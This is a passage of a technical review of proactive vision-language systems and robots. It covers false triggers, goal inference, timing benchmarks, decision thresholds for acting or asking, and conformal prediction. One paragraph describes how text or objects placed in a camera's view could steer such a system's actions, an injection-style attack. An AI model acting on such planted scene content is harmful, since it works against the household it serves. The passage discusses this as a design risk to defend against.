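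A low rate of false triggers is also easy to get by doing almost nothing. Dispider, another system in the comparison, made fewer unmatched responses than ProAgent but had an F1 of 1.09 percent, which means that it was hardly ever useful. Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, saw both failures across 12 models. General-purpose models tended to respond too often, and models built for proactive use tended to stay silent. In videos of imminent road accidents, a small general model called Qwen2.5-VL-3B responded three or more times in 53 of 100 warning windows. MMDuet2, built to speak up unprompted, did not respond in any of them, and JoyVL was silent in 79 percent. (The paper's text gives these last two figures the other way round, but MMDuet2's score of zero on the task settles which is right.)

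### Where the error enters

A false trigger looks the same from across the room whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on where the mistake came in.

The error may be in perception, where the description of the scene is already wrong. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (Li, Kamalakannan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on videos of 29 healthy people and 51 stroke survivors doing everyday tasks such as combing their hair. In half-second segments where only one hand was moving, a vision-language model described the still hand as moving in over 60 percent of cases, presumably because of the other hand. Cropping the picture around one arm helped somewhat, but not when the hands overlapped. In the kitchen, such an error could mean mistaking a hand resting beside the knife for one reaching for it. The same family of models did much better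 at identifying the broad activity. With instructions tuned on two healthy volunteers, one model identified which of nine activities a video showed 77.5 percent of the time, using only eight frames. This fits the *EgoToM* results, where the gist of a scene was also easier to identify than its details.

Sound can fail in the same way. In one recording by Veerabadran and colleagues, the wearer said aloud that he was looking for his keys, but the speech software returned an empty transcript, so the model did not receive this clue.

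In a goal error, the system correctly identifies what a person is doing but misjudges why. For example, it registers that someone has picked up a knife and guesses that they will slice something, when they intend to wash the knife. Higher-resolution images won't fix this error, but a longer history of the person's actions or a few more seconds of waiting might.

A system with the right goal can still choose the wrong way to help. *VisualActBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 vision-language models on what should be done in 1,074 videos, and compared their answers with 3,733 actions that people had written and ranked by priority. The models fell furthest short on actions that were both proactive and important. More recent models have not closed this gap. In the test by Cui and colleagues, the best model overall, GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 74.64 out of 100 on accident warnings but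 29.85 on helping people with tasks such as packing a bag or tidying a desk. Each packing or tidying video contained at least one deliberate mistake, and the model had to point it out or suggest the next step while that was still useful. The score falls with every second of delay and every repeated response, so it measures timing and restraint as well as judgement. Luna was also given only the last 16 frames, taken one per second, which is a handicap when a mistake depends on something the person did two minutes earlier. Both tests require only answers in words, whereas a system that moves objects can also choose the wrong object or put it in the wrong place.

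In a shared room, the system can also help the wrong person. If one cook reaches for the knife while another stands by the bread, the cutting board goes to whichever cook the software linked to the bread. Or the system might identify one person's need but deliver to another because the two swapped places while it was computing. Many benchmarks can't detect this error. Veerabadran and colleagues, for example, kept other participants out of their recordings for privacy, so the recordings contain no second person to confuse with the first.

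A change of mind differs from all of these, because every estimate may have been correct when the system made it. The person was going to slice the loaf, then the phone rang. Bayes' rule handles this badly if the software treats the goal as fixed. Suppose twenty observations in a row each favour slicing over washing by two to one. The odds have then shifted by a factor of about a million, and it takes twenty equally strong observations in the other direction to undo that. The usual repair is to assume that at every step there is a small chance *h* that the person has picked a new goal:

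P<sub>new</sub>(*g*) = (1 − *h*) × P<sub>old</sub>(*g*) + *h* × P<sub>start</sub>(*g*)

With *h* at 2 percent and washing at 20 percent in the starting estimate, seven or eight contrary observations are enough. A larger *h* speeds recovery but makes the estimate less stable, so the trivet sets off, stops and sets off again. Object Agents has the same trade-off without an explicit *h*, because its language model receives its own last goal as an input. Contreras and colleagues designed their system to adapt when the operator's intent changes, but they had yet to test how quickly it does so.

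Someone can also cause such errors on purpose. ProAgent, as Yang and colleagues describe it, derives its task from what the cameras and microphones pick up. The scene is its input, as a typed request is a chatbot's, so anyone who can place text or objects in view may influence what it does, including a guest, a child or whoever printed the label on a parcel. The cameras may show an object and the text on it without showing who put it there or why. This argument rests on how such systems are built and doesn't show how often an attempt would succeed, but it is a good reason to keep the limits on what a device may do where nothing in the room can alter them.

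### Reading needs from faces and posture

*AToM-Bot* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to infer a person's need directly from their appearance. Ding, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4V, one of the first widely used vision-language models, a single picture from a robot's head camera. They prompted the model to describe the person's facial expression, gaze, head direction, gestures and posture, along with the lighting and nearby objects. From these it inferred physical states such as thirst or discomfort and mental states such as attention and desire, then a need, then a task that a one-armed robot on wheels could carry out.

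The researchers staged 16 scenes in an office, a home gym, a living room and a kitchen, including someone eating spicy food and someone asleep on a sofa. They showed pictures of the scenes to 118 people aged 18 to 33, who wrote down what they thought the person needed and rated the robot's answer from 1 to 7. The average rating was 6.42 (the abstract gives 6.19). The paper's text gives the similarity between the robot's answers and the most common human ones as 72.8 percent, but the figures in the results table average 59.2 percent. When the robot acted on its plan, it succeeded 69.4 percent of the time.

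These ratings are weaker evidence about needs than they seem. The raters were onlookers, who can find "she needs a blanket" sensible even when the sleeper is already too warm. They also disagreed with each other. On average, only about 57 percent of their answers fell into the same group as the robot's, and for someone doing a balance exercise the share was 36 percent. An answer can therefore get a high rating even when several others are just as plausible. Most importantly, Ding and colleagues assumed that every scene contained at least one need that was visible in a single frame. A system can't produce a false trigger in a test where help is always called for, so the trial doesn't measure how often false triggers would occur, which is the central question in the base-rate example. They list scenes without any need as future work.

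In *Mind the Motions*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025) took four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows and labeled what the gestures and postures in them conveyed. They included some conspicuous movements that meant nothing in particular. When a movement carried a meaning, GPT-o1 chose the right one from four options 64.9 percent of the time and human experts 76.3 percent. When it carried none, the experts' accuracy rose to 86.3 percent and GPT-o1's fell to 50.6 percent. Qwen 2.5-3B, a smaller model, got none of these cases right because it attached a meaning to every movement.

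When asked in words what a gesture such as crossed arms might signify, the larger of the same models matched or beat psychologists. They did worse at spotting whether a given gesture appeared in a clip, where GPT-o1 scored 45.0 percent on a yes-or-no question and experts scored 89.0 percent. They also read meaning into gestures that may have meant nothing. Annotators interpreted each movement using a popular dictionary of body language by Joe Navarro, so a "right" answer is one that agrees with their reading, which may differ from what the person felt. Many of the people on screen were also acting. Both models are old by now, and newer ones may over-read less. But over-reading is the main concern in a system that moves objects, because it could lower a shelf when someone merely scratched their neck while looking at it.

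### Whose behaviour gets misread

An average score can hide large differences between people. Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gesture*, collected judgements of 25 gestures across 85 countries from annotators in the regions concerned, then asked models whether each gesture would cause offence there. Llama-3.2-11b-Vision was right 65 percent of the time for the United States and 48.3 percent elsewhere. GPT-4o correctly identified 87 percent of the offensive gestures but only 42 percent of the harmless ones, another case of over-reading. The study tested whether gestures offend, not what the people making them need, but the 25 include beckoning and pointing, which people might well direct at a moving table. *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the handling of such cultural differences as largely unexplored. Ding and colleagues encountered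 them unintentionally when their participants and the robot proposed different remedies for spicy food and an upset stomach, which the researchers attributed mainly to cultural background.

The most reassuring result on age comes from *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), which compares how well four models recognise simple actions in video. For people over 50, three of them were within 0.2 percentage points of their overall accuracy, and Gemini was about 2 points below its own. However, between 66 and 88 percent of all the models' answers were "standing". A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer will look fair whenever the groups stand for similar amounts of time, so the result is little evidence of how well it would recognise an older person lowering themselves into a chair.

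Stating a person's age in the prompt can also distort a model's inferences about them. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) analyses 61,200 responses in which models judged how images would emotionally affect people of different ages, and finds behaviour consistent with stereotypes about older adults. The people were imagined, so the study doesn't test how models interpret a real 80-year-old on camera. But it suggests that adding "the resident is 82" to a household system's instructions could change its guesses for reasons unrelated to the resident.

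For disabled people, errors begin with how the system perceives their bodies. *SAFER-Activities* (2026) reports that software for locating body joints had the most difficulty with the knees, ankles and heads of wheelchair users, probably because these were partly hidden when the person was not facing the camera. A ceiling camera would miss other parts of the body, so a designer would need to measure the software's accuracy again for each room.

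In the stroke study, a model's counts of functional movements, such as reaching for an object or carrying it, were off by more than 50 percent even for healthy people, and somewhat more for patients. On a highly structured task, tuned instructions and extra processing reduced the error to within 25 percent, but only for healthy and mildly impaired participants. Even with perfect tracking, a system would infer the wrong goal every day for someone whose arm no longer takes the direct route, if its likelihood assumes efficient movement. Under that assumption, a roundabout reach is evidence that the person is heading for something else.

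## Choosing the moment to act

A system can infer the right goal and choose the right kind of help but still be useless because it acts at the wrong time. If the trivet starts moving after the cook has put down the hot tray, it arrives too late to stop the tray scorching the counter. If it starts while the cook is still chopping vegetables where the tray will go, it gets in the way and may have to move again before the oven opens.

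*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines the period in which a safety warning is useful. This period starts at *r*, the earliest frame in which something visible justifies a warning, and ends at *a* − *τ*, where *a* is when the accident begins and *τ* is the lead time someone needs to react. Most of the paper's results use a lead time of one second. In one of its videos, an infant starts climbing the rail of a crib about 8 seconds before falling over it. In another, the car ahead brakes 1.5 seconds before a collision with a cyclist.

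A machine that moves an object has to include the movement in its lead time. Suppose a cook takes four seconds to carry a tray to the counter, and a trivet takes two and a half seconds to roll into place. The system then has a second and a half to detect the tray, work out what to do and send the command.

Waiting usually improves the inference but uses up this period. In the knife example, the turn towards the sink distinguished washing from slicing, but by then it would have been too late to offer a chopping board to someone who meant to slice. Patel and Chernova criticise methods that help only once they have settled on one goal, because with many possible goals this can leave no time to act.

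The right moment also varies between people. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), a human operator controlled a robot remotely and adjusted the timing of handovers to each participant. The robot's autonomous policy performed worse than the operator. Its errors suggested that it needed to account for gestures, gaze and body movements as well as task progress.

### One model for when, another for what

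ProAgent, which Yang and colleagues built at the Harbin Institute of Technology, uses a separate model to decide when to act. It shares its name with an earlier system from a different group, *ProAgent* (2025), which runs on augmented-reality glasses and uses data from mobile and wearable devices. From here on, ProAgent refers to the Harbin system. *OmniPro* (2026), a benchmark for proactive video models, distinguishes models that signal speech or silence as part of generating their text from systems that leave this choice to a small separate module. ProAgent has a separate module, but that module is itself a language model.

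The timing model, StreamingJev, is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-4B, a fairly small open model. At each time *t* it computes

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *f*(*I*<sub>≤t</sub>, *c*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t</sub>)

where *I*<sub>≤t</sub> is everything observed so far, *c*<sub>t</sub> is the system's standing role or the condition it should watch for, and *s*<sub>t</sub> records whether a response is already under way. The output *y*<sub>t</sub> is either "silence" or "response". If nothing is under way, these mean wait and start. During a response, they mean stop and continue.

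Staying still is therefore a decision the model makes again at every update. In the main test it made about 4.75 decisions a second, which would be roughly 274,000 in a 16-hour day. In most rooms, nearly all of these decisions should be "silence".

A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, determines the response. It processes the same observations while the timing model is still selecting silence, so it has less left to process when a response is needed. The response can be a sentence for a speech program to read aloud or a function call to a connected device, such as a robot vacuum. Before passing on a call, the software checks that the device is available and the call is correctly formatted. A vacuum's reply might confirm only that it has accepted the job, so the system still has to observe whether the floor gets cleaned.

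In the tests, the larger model worked from the scene at the moment the timing model chose to respond. If the cook turned towards the stovetop half a second later, the response would still be based on the earlier scene. The system did not queue new triggers while the larger model was busy, so a second need that arose during that time would have to trigger a response again later. An outdated sentence may do little harm, but a system that moves objects would need to check the scene again before moving them.

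To run several times a second, ProAgent reuses earlier computation and drops parts of each new image that barely differ from the previous one. In a separate efficiency test with 3,768 decisions, its shortcuts together cut the median computing time from 347 to 147 milliseconds. Dropping parts of the image changed 51 of the decisions (1.35 percent). Even this small share could matter, because some needs first show up as a small visual change, such as the first bubbles at the edge of a pan.

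### Training with the future hidden

Videos rarely come with labels that mark when help would have been useful. Yang and colleagues built an automated process that made 224,268 training sequences from 20,258 videos, many of which show people following instructions or doing practical tasks. The process uses the full recording, including the outcome, to mark when a response is justified. If a pot boils over at the end, for example, the process can mark the earlier moment when the foam was rising. But the timing model trains only on images from before each decision, so it has to learn to respond to the foam without access to the outcome.

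The sequences contain about 2.06 million labelled decisions. In some sequences, the model is told to watch for a stated condition, while in others it is only given a role or shown an unusual event. Periods when it was unclear whether a response was justified are left out. This avoids training the model on doubtful labels, but those are often the moments when a household system would most need to choose well.

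The training data is also far more eventful than a home. "Response" is the correct output for 47 percent of the decisions, and the training weights "start" 1.5 times as heavily as "wait". Most sequences sample one image a second, and none has more than 17 images. The model was therefore not trained on needs that depend on events ten minutes earlier, such as whether the tray went into the oven or came out of it.

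### What the timing scores measure

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues took 200 videos from ProactiveVideoQA, an existing set of questions about videos that marks the period when each answer would be timely. Half of the videos were first-person recordings and half came from the web. In one condition, the system received the original question as a stated objective, such as explaining the steps in preparing an avocado. In the other, it received only a standing role, such as a cooking assistant who should attend to progress, utensils and safety. The marked periods were the same in both conditions.

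A response counted as a match if its first text appeared within a marked period, and each period could match only one response. These counts go into the same F1 formula as before. Suppose ten moments call for help and a system responds four times, three of them at a right moment. That makes three matches, one unmatched response and seven misses:

F1 = (2 × 3) / (2 × 3 + 1 + 7) ≈ 43 percent

| System | F1, stated objective | Unmatched per minute | F1, role only | Unmatched per minute | Seconds to first text, role only |
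|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 42.43% | 0.04 | 33.45% | 0.18 | 1.14 |
| ProAgent with untrained timing model | 30.49% | 0.70 | 28.72% | 0.62 | 1.16 |
| LiveStar | 34.16% | 9.71 | 31.98% | 7.65 | 2.31 |
| Claude | 36.16% | 2.05 | 27.91% | 1.53 | 14.55 |
| GPT-6 | 32.44% | 2.49 | 25.66% | 1.32 | 19.81 |
| Gemini | 31.56% | 2.29 | 22.59% | 0.82 | 14.96 |
| Dispider | 10.16% | 0.90 | 1.09% | 0.05 | 2.85 |

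ProAgent had the best F1 in both conditions but still missed many of the marked periods. If a system never responds at a wrong moment, an average F1 of 42 percent means it catches an average of 27 to 42 percent of the marked periods per video, depending on how the misses are spread across videos. With a stated objective, ProAgent made so few unmatched responses that the share it caught is probably close to this range.

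Dispider's low rate of false triggers came from hardly ever responding usefully, and a system that never responded would have no false triggers at all. By contrast, LiveStar's F1 with only a role was close to ProAgent's, but it made more than 40 times as many unmatched responses. Comparing these systems therefore requires both F1 and the rate of false triggers.

The untrained timing model is the most informative comparison, because it was tested with the same larger model and inputs. Training raised F1 by about 12 percentage points with a stated objective and about 5 with only a role. The delay hardly changed, so the improvement came from better decisions about when to respond.

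F1 doesn't measure what a response says, so Yang and colleagues also checked whether responses within each marked period covered all the essential information in the reference answer. ProAgent's did for 14 percent of the answers with a stated objective and 12 percent with only a role. GPT-6's did for 15 percent with an objective but 3 percent with only a role. Partial answers can still be useful, and ProAgent led on a score that gives credit for them and for responding early. With only a role, ProAgent scored 0.51, while GPT-6 scored 0.26, just above the 0.25 given to a system that stays silent throughout.

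### The effect of delay

Across both conditions, ProAgent took about 1.1 seconds to produce its first text, while the three closed models, which Yang and colleagues reached over a network, took between 14.6 and 19.8 seconds. With that delay, a closed model could recognise the infant's climb in the first frame and still respond after the fall. GPT-6 made only about one decision every 16 seconds in the role condition, so it could also miss a short event. The measured delay includes network transfer and the provider's processing, so it is a poor guide to how fast these models would run on a computer in the same room.

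The larger models overtake ProAgent's timing model when delay doesn't count. In a 250-question test, the video in effect paused for each decision, and a system was correct if its first response came within two seconds of the reference time. ProAgent's model scored 57.2 percent, up from 11.6 percent before training, while GPT-6 scored 73.2 percent, Claude Fable 5 71.6 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 80.0 percent. The larger models apparently judge the moment better when they are told what to look for, but are too slow to do so live. ProAgent's advantage in live use may therefore shrink as large models get faster.

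Of the timing model's 107 errors in this test, 71 were premature responses, 10 were late responses and 26 were misses. A spoken reminder that comes a few seconds early may still be useful, but an object that moves early may enter a space someone is still using.

### What 0.18 a minute would mean over a day

At ProAgent's rate of 0.18 unmatched responses a minute, a 16-hour day would produce about 173, or roughly one in every 1,600 decisions. The rate with a stated objective would produce about 38 a day, and GPT-6's rate with only a role would produce about 1,270.

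Like the hourly figures, these totals indicate rough scale and do not predict the rate in a home. A quiet room would tend to lower the rate, but pets, visitors and televisions could cause false triggers that the videos did not, and nobody has measured the net effect.

Some unmatched responses may also have been welcome, because the marked periods were based on the original question even when the system received only a role. If the marked periods concerned the avocado and a cooking assistant warned about a knife near the edge of the counter, the test would count the warning as a false trigger. A second useful comment within the same period would also count against the system. The mismatch between the role and the marked periods may also explain part of the drop in F1 between the two conditions.

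The outputs were text, so an unmatched response took up at most a moment of someone's attention. The rate can't show how often a mug or table would have moved, because the system had no such object to move and might have responded differently if it had.

### Testing silence directly

*InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes 69 videos in which the event the system should report never happens, so the system should stay silent throughout. JoyAI-VL, a system designed for live interaction, responded in 62 of them. According to the paper, ProactiveVideoQA, the source of ProAgent's 200 videos, has no such cases. ProAgent's low rate of unmatched responses was therefore measured on videos in which something did call for a response.

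They also tested near misses, moments that resemble the event without completing it. To pass a set, a system had to respond on time to at least one real event and stay silent at every near miss in the same video. The best open model passed 14 of 53 sets. A room that moves objects would similarly have to distinguish a cook who is about to put down a tray from one who is only shifting their grip.

Song and colleagues then deleted responses at random to test whether a talkative system only needed to say less. This improved the silence score but also removed correct responses. Deleting only the unnecessary responses raised the silence score to 100 without worsening timing. Like random deletion, changing the response threshold of an older model, VideoLLM-online, reduced one kind of error but increased the other. To fix poor timing, a designer has to make the system better at telling which responses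 to withhold, not just make it quieter.

Some of these failures would matter less for objects. When asked to report each green light in one video, Qwen3-VL-8B gave 104 responses, of which four were on time, five were premature and 95 were repeats. Each prompt started afresh, so the model had no record of its earlier answers. Repeating a command to send a trivet to the same spot would change nothing once the trivet was there. The five premature responses would be a more serious problem for a moving object.

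Volunteers who responded during live playback scored 53.6 out of 100 overall, so some of the reference times are probably debatable. Only systems that had access to the whole video or took around half a minute for each decision scored higher. Half a minute is far too slow to help with a hot tray, although it might be fast enough to notice that someone is about to leave without their keys.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off between catching hazards and raising false alarms. They tested 13 models on 481 videos that led to an accident and 259 safe ones. No model exceeded 20.0 percent on the strictest measure, which required the first warning to fall within the useful period and name the right hazard. Models that caught more hazards also tended to warn in more of the safe videos. The correlation was 0.64, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so the trade-off is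 a tendency among these models and not a fixed limit. The models did better on daily life than on driving, perhaps because a child on a crib rail looks unusual, while traffic just before a crash can look normal. The test removed time pressure, so it measured the models' judgement but not their speed.

The definition of "on time" can change a result considerably. In *ProactEgoMem* (2026), a benchmark that uses first-person video, most models started between 30 and 60 percent of interventions on time under a loose tolerance. With a tolerance one-fifth as wide, the range fell to between 5 and 20 percent. Cui and colleagues trained a small model to warn of road accidents, and its score rose from 41.78 to 87.59 when early warnings could earn credit, but only from 30.93 to 32.88 when they could not. The training had mainly taught the model to warn sooner. That is valuable in a car, but acting sooner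 would be a doubtful improvement for a shelf that unfolds into a hallway. The model's score on helping people with tasks stayed at about 9.

### Sixty cases with a robot

Yang and colleagues also tested ProAgent on Reachy Mini, a small robot, in 60 physical situations. Twenty called for guidance during an activity, 20 for a warning, and 20 for recognising what someone needed and engaging with them. The system received a general role and a list of what the robot could do, but no description of the event or the right response.

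On average, ProAgent acted within 1.28 seconds of the reference time for guidance, 1.26 for warnings and 1.98 for interaction. Its completion scores, which measure the share of required events that happened correctly and in the right order, were 0.910 for guidance and 0.893 for warnings, compared with 0.821 and 0.827 for Gemini 3, the best competitor in both groups. For interaction, ProAgent scored 0.849 and the best competitor, GPT-6-Astra, scored 0.676. Each group had 20 cases, so one complete failure changes the score by 0.05. The lead on interaction is therefore more convincing than the lead on warnings, which amounts to little more than one case.

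The timing figure treats a second early and a second late as the same error. An average error of 1.26 seconds would also matter much more with the car, where there are 1.5 seconds to respond, than with the crib, where there are 8. Every case had a reference time for an intervention, and the published results include no count of unnecessary actions. The trials therefore provide evidence that ProAgent can respond to a need at about the right time, but very little evidence about whether it would leave people alone when they needed nothing.

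They also involved little of what a system like Object Agents does. Yang and colleagues describe four recorded scenes, separate from the 60 scored cases. In one, someone sits down holding their lower leg, and the robot approaches and stays nearby. In another, a person who is about to leave goes back for a forgotten phone and picks it up themselves. The robot moves in some of these scenes, but it doesn't carry anything. Neither score measures contact or injury, so a robot could bump into someone and still get full marks if it completed the required events on time.

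Yang and colleagues caution that a timely response to recorded video does not establish physical benefit. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to compare outcomes with and without the system, as Patel and Chernova propose. In the scene with the painful leg, the recording shows that the robot came closer, but not whether the person wanted it there or felt better.

Results can also depend on which benefit researchers measure. In the main trial of *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, 18 people built a seven-layer tower of coloured blocks from memory. They worked alone, with a mobile robot that helped on request, and with one that brought blocks and pointed out errors unasked. They took longer with the robot than alone, but 67 percent preferred the robot that acted unasked and 78 percent judged it the most useful.

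## When to act, when to ask and when to wait

ProAgent's split between a timing model and a response model doesn't require more evidence for moving a knife than for speaking a reminder. How sure a system needs to be depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong guess would be, and the mathematics for setting that threshold is much older than vision-language models.

### The action threshold

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how to decide when a program should act, using LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that offered to open people's calendars as they read their email. LookOut estimated from the text of each message how likely the reader was to want to schedule something. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the reader wants the calendar and whether the program opens it. Each has a utility, a number for how good that outcome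 is for the user, and the program should act when acting has a higher expected utility than not acting.

Only two differences between the four utilities matter. *B* is the benefit of wanted help, meaning how much better off the person is with help than without it when there is a need. *C* is the cost of unwanted action, meaning how much worse off they are when the system acts and there was no need. If *p* is the probability of a need, acting is worth this much more than doing nothing, on average:

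*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

The result is positive when *pB* is greater than *C* − *pC*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the system should act only when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* = 1 for both a napkin and a knife, and the harm from an unwanted napkin is 4, the threshold for moving the napkin is 4/5, or 0.8. If the harm from an unwanted knife is 1,000, its threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. A system that estimates a 90 percent chance that each is wanted should move the napkin but not the knife. The difference between the thresholds is clearer as odds, which are 4 to 1 for the napkin and 1,000 to 1 for the knife.

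*B* and *C* also change from one minute to the next. Horvitz points out that unwanted action does more harm when someone is absorbed in another task, which raises *C*, and that failing to help does more harm when they are in a hurry, which raises *B*. A cook rushing across the kitchen with a hot tray is both absorbed and in a hurry, and if *B* and *C* both double, the threshold stays the same.

In the earlier base-rate example, only 19 percent of the moments that triggered the system were real needs. A system with no other information should not have moved even the napkin.

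### Asking first

LookOut had a third choice, which was to ask. Let a question cost 0.2 for the interruption, and let the answer always be right. The system then helps only when help is wanted, so asking is worth *pB* − 0.2. For the napkin, the three choices compare as follows:

- Waiting is worth 0.
- Asking is worth *p* − 0.2.
- Acting is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is 5*p* − 4.

Asking is better than waiting when *p* > 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 5*p* − 4 > *p* − 0.2, which simplifies to 4*p* > 3.8, or *p* > 0.95. The system should therefore wait below 0.2, ask from 0.2 to 0.95 and act above that. Between 0.8 and 0.95, a system that could not ask would move the napkin.

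If a question costs *q*, the lower boundary is *q*/*B* and the upper boundary is 1 − *q*/*C*. The table uses *B* = 1 and *q* = 0.2, and its costs are invented.

| Movement | Cost if unwanted | Act above, if it can't ask | Ask between | Act above, if it can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a mug's handle | 0.25 | 0.2 | never | 0.2 |
| Moving a napkin | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Moving a knife | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.2 and 0.9998 | 0.9998 |

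With the mug, a question is nearly as annoying as the mistake, so there is no point in asking. Where asking is worthwhile, the severity of a mistake affects only the upper boundary, between asking and acting. If mistakes are worse, the system asks in some cases where it would otherwise have acted, but the range in which it waits stays the same.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) finds the same pattern in a richer model, where a robot has to execute, question or refuse an instruction. The system isn't proactive, because a person supplies the task, but the choice has the same form. The operator fills in a table of penalties, such as 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it when the probability of "clear" is above 18/19 (about 0.95), refuse when it is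 below 0.4 and ask in between. Raising the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction changes only the threshold between executing and asking.

Real questions are worse than the ideal one partly because they take time, and the trivet had only a second and a half to spare. If help is worth half as much by the time the answer comes, asking about the napkin is worth 0.5*p* − 0.2, and the range of *p* in which asking is the best choice shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.84. If the answer comes after the tray has landed, asking is never better than waiting.

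People can also answer wrongly, which matters most for the knife. If they absent-mindedly answer "yes" to 1 percent of offers they don't want, the expected loss from asking rises by 0.01 × 1,000 × (1 − *p*), and asking beats waiting only when *p* is above 0.93 instead of 0.2. Derner's condition for when asking is worthwhile includes this term. The loss from asking the question, plus the expected loss from the decision made after the answer, must be lower than the expected loss from the better choice without asking.

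A "yes" also gives permission for that action, which passing the threshold does not.

### How a system can tell that it is unsure

These thresholds are useful only if *p* is reliable, and a language model's own percentages may not be. Conformal prediction can work with unreliable percentages. It uses labelled past cases to find how low the model's confidence in the right answer tends to go, then keeps every option whose confidence is above that level.

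Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, were the first, as far as they knew, to apply it to robots that plan with a language model. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, works like this:

1. Researchers collect a set of situations, 400 in this case, and label the right next action in each.
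2. In each situation, a language model proposes four actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The probability that the model gives to each option's letter serves as its confidence.
3. Each situation gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model nearly overlooked the right answer.
4. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate *ε*, such as 15 percent. The software sorts the *N* scores and takes the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. Here 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, so it takes the 341st smallest, called *q̂*.
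5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q̂*. If one is left, it acts. If several are left, it asks the person to choose.

If *q̂* is 0.7, for instance, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. If its confidence is 0.5 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it keeps both and asks. If its confidence in the plastic bowl is 0.8, it keeps only that option and goes ahead.

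The guarantee is that the options kept will include the right one with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*. To see why, add the new situation's score to the 400 old ones. If the new situation comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 401 ranks, and the chance that it lands in the first 341 is 341/401, just over 85 percent. (This is an average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have collected. Ren and colleagues adjust the cut-off so that the guarantee holds with 99 percent probability for the set they have.)

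The argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A worse model rules out fewer options, so the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E but still met the 85 percent target for choosing the right plan. It needed help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for Google's PaLM-2L.

In an office kitchen, a real robot completed 76 percent of tasks with KnowNo and 51 percent when it never asked for help. The 76 percent is below the target because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan, which was right 87 percent of the time, and a robot can still fail to carry out a good plan. The guarantee also holds only if the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and the person answers faithfully.

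A room that acts unasked would also need "do nothing" as one of its options. Because doing nothing is nearly always right, a system that kept only that option every time would easily meet an 85 percent target and miss every need. A designer would therefore have to calibrate separately on moments that call for help. The guarantee also counts every failure equally, so the 15 percent of cases in which it allows failure could include every case involving a knife.

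The hardest assumption to meet in a home is that new cases resemble the old ones. People have guests, rearrange the counter and buy a new kettle. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that the guarantees "collapse" after such changes, and they use more conservative versions of the method to allow for some difference between the calibration data and the real environment. A system can also cause the shift itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that updating a system's safety margins changes its behaviour and therefore the data it meets next, which can invalidate the guarantee. Patel and Chernova's simulated households show how large this effect can be.

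Ren and colleagues address part of this problem. When a task has several steps, each action affects the next situation, so they calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by the correct step in which the robot had the least confidence. This accounts for the effects of the robot's own actions within a task, but not for a household that changes its habits over a month because the trivets move.

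### Overconfidence and too many questions

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to trust the raw confidence of models that control robots. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) presents the first study of calibration in models that turn images and instructions directly into motor commands. It found that these models were miscalibrated and proposed two lightweight remedies: combining the confidence from several wordings of the same instruction, and rescaling confidence separately for each part of the action. *Prune-Then-Plan* (2025), which concerns robots that explore a building to answer questions about it, cites several studies in which vision-language models were often overconfident. It therefore lets the model only reject directions to explore, and a conventional planner makes the final choice.

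Prompting a model to reason step by step can cause the opposite problem. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested a robot arm that put a cup into one of two bins or a peg into one of two holes. The system generates ten candidate movements, predicts the outcome of each, describes the outcomes in words and has a vision-language model choose among them. When the model was simply asked for probabilities, its answers were poorly calibrated. When it reasoned step by step first, it treated nearly every case as ambiguous, and the robot asked for clarification almost every time.

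What worked best was to separate what the person might want from which movement would achieve it. One of their instructions is to put the block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". If all ten candidate movements go to the right, a direct question to the model favours the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list the possible intentions *θ* (the person is right-handed, or left-handed) with a probability for each, then judge each option *y* under each intention:

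P(*y*) = Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(*y* | *θ*) × P(*θ*)

Under the left-handed possibility, the robot now assigns some probability to "none of the above". If the conformal step leaves only that option, the robot asks the person to guide the movement by hand, because a verbal answer wouldn't help. With this change, the system met its 85 percent target with fewer needless questions than the other methods. The tests used 40 cases per task, drawn from the same distribution as the 80 calibration cases, so they don't show how the system would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

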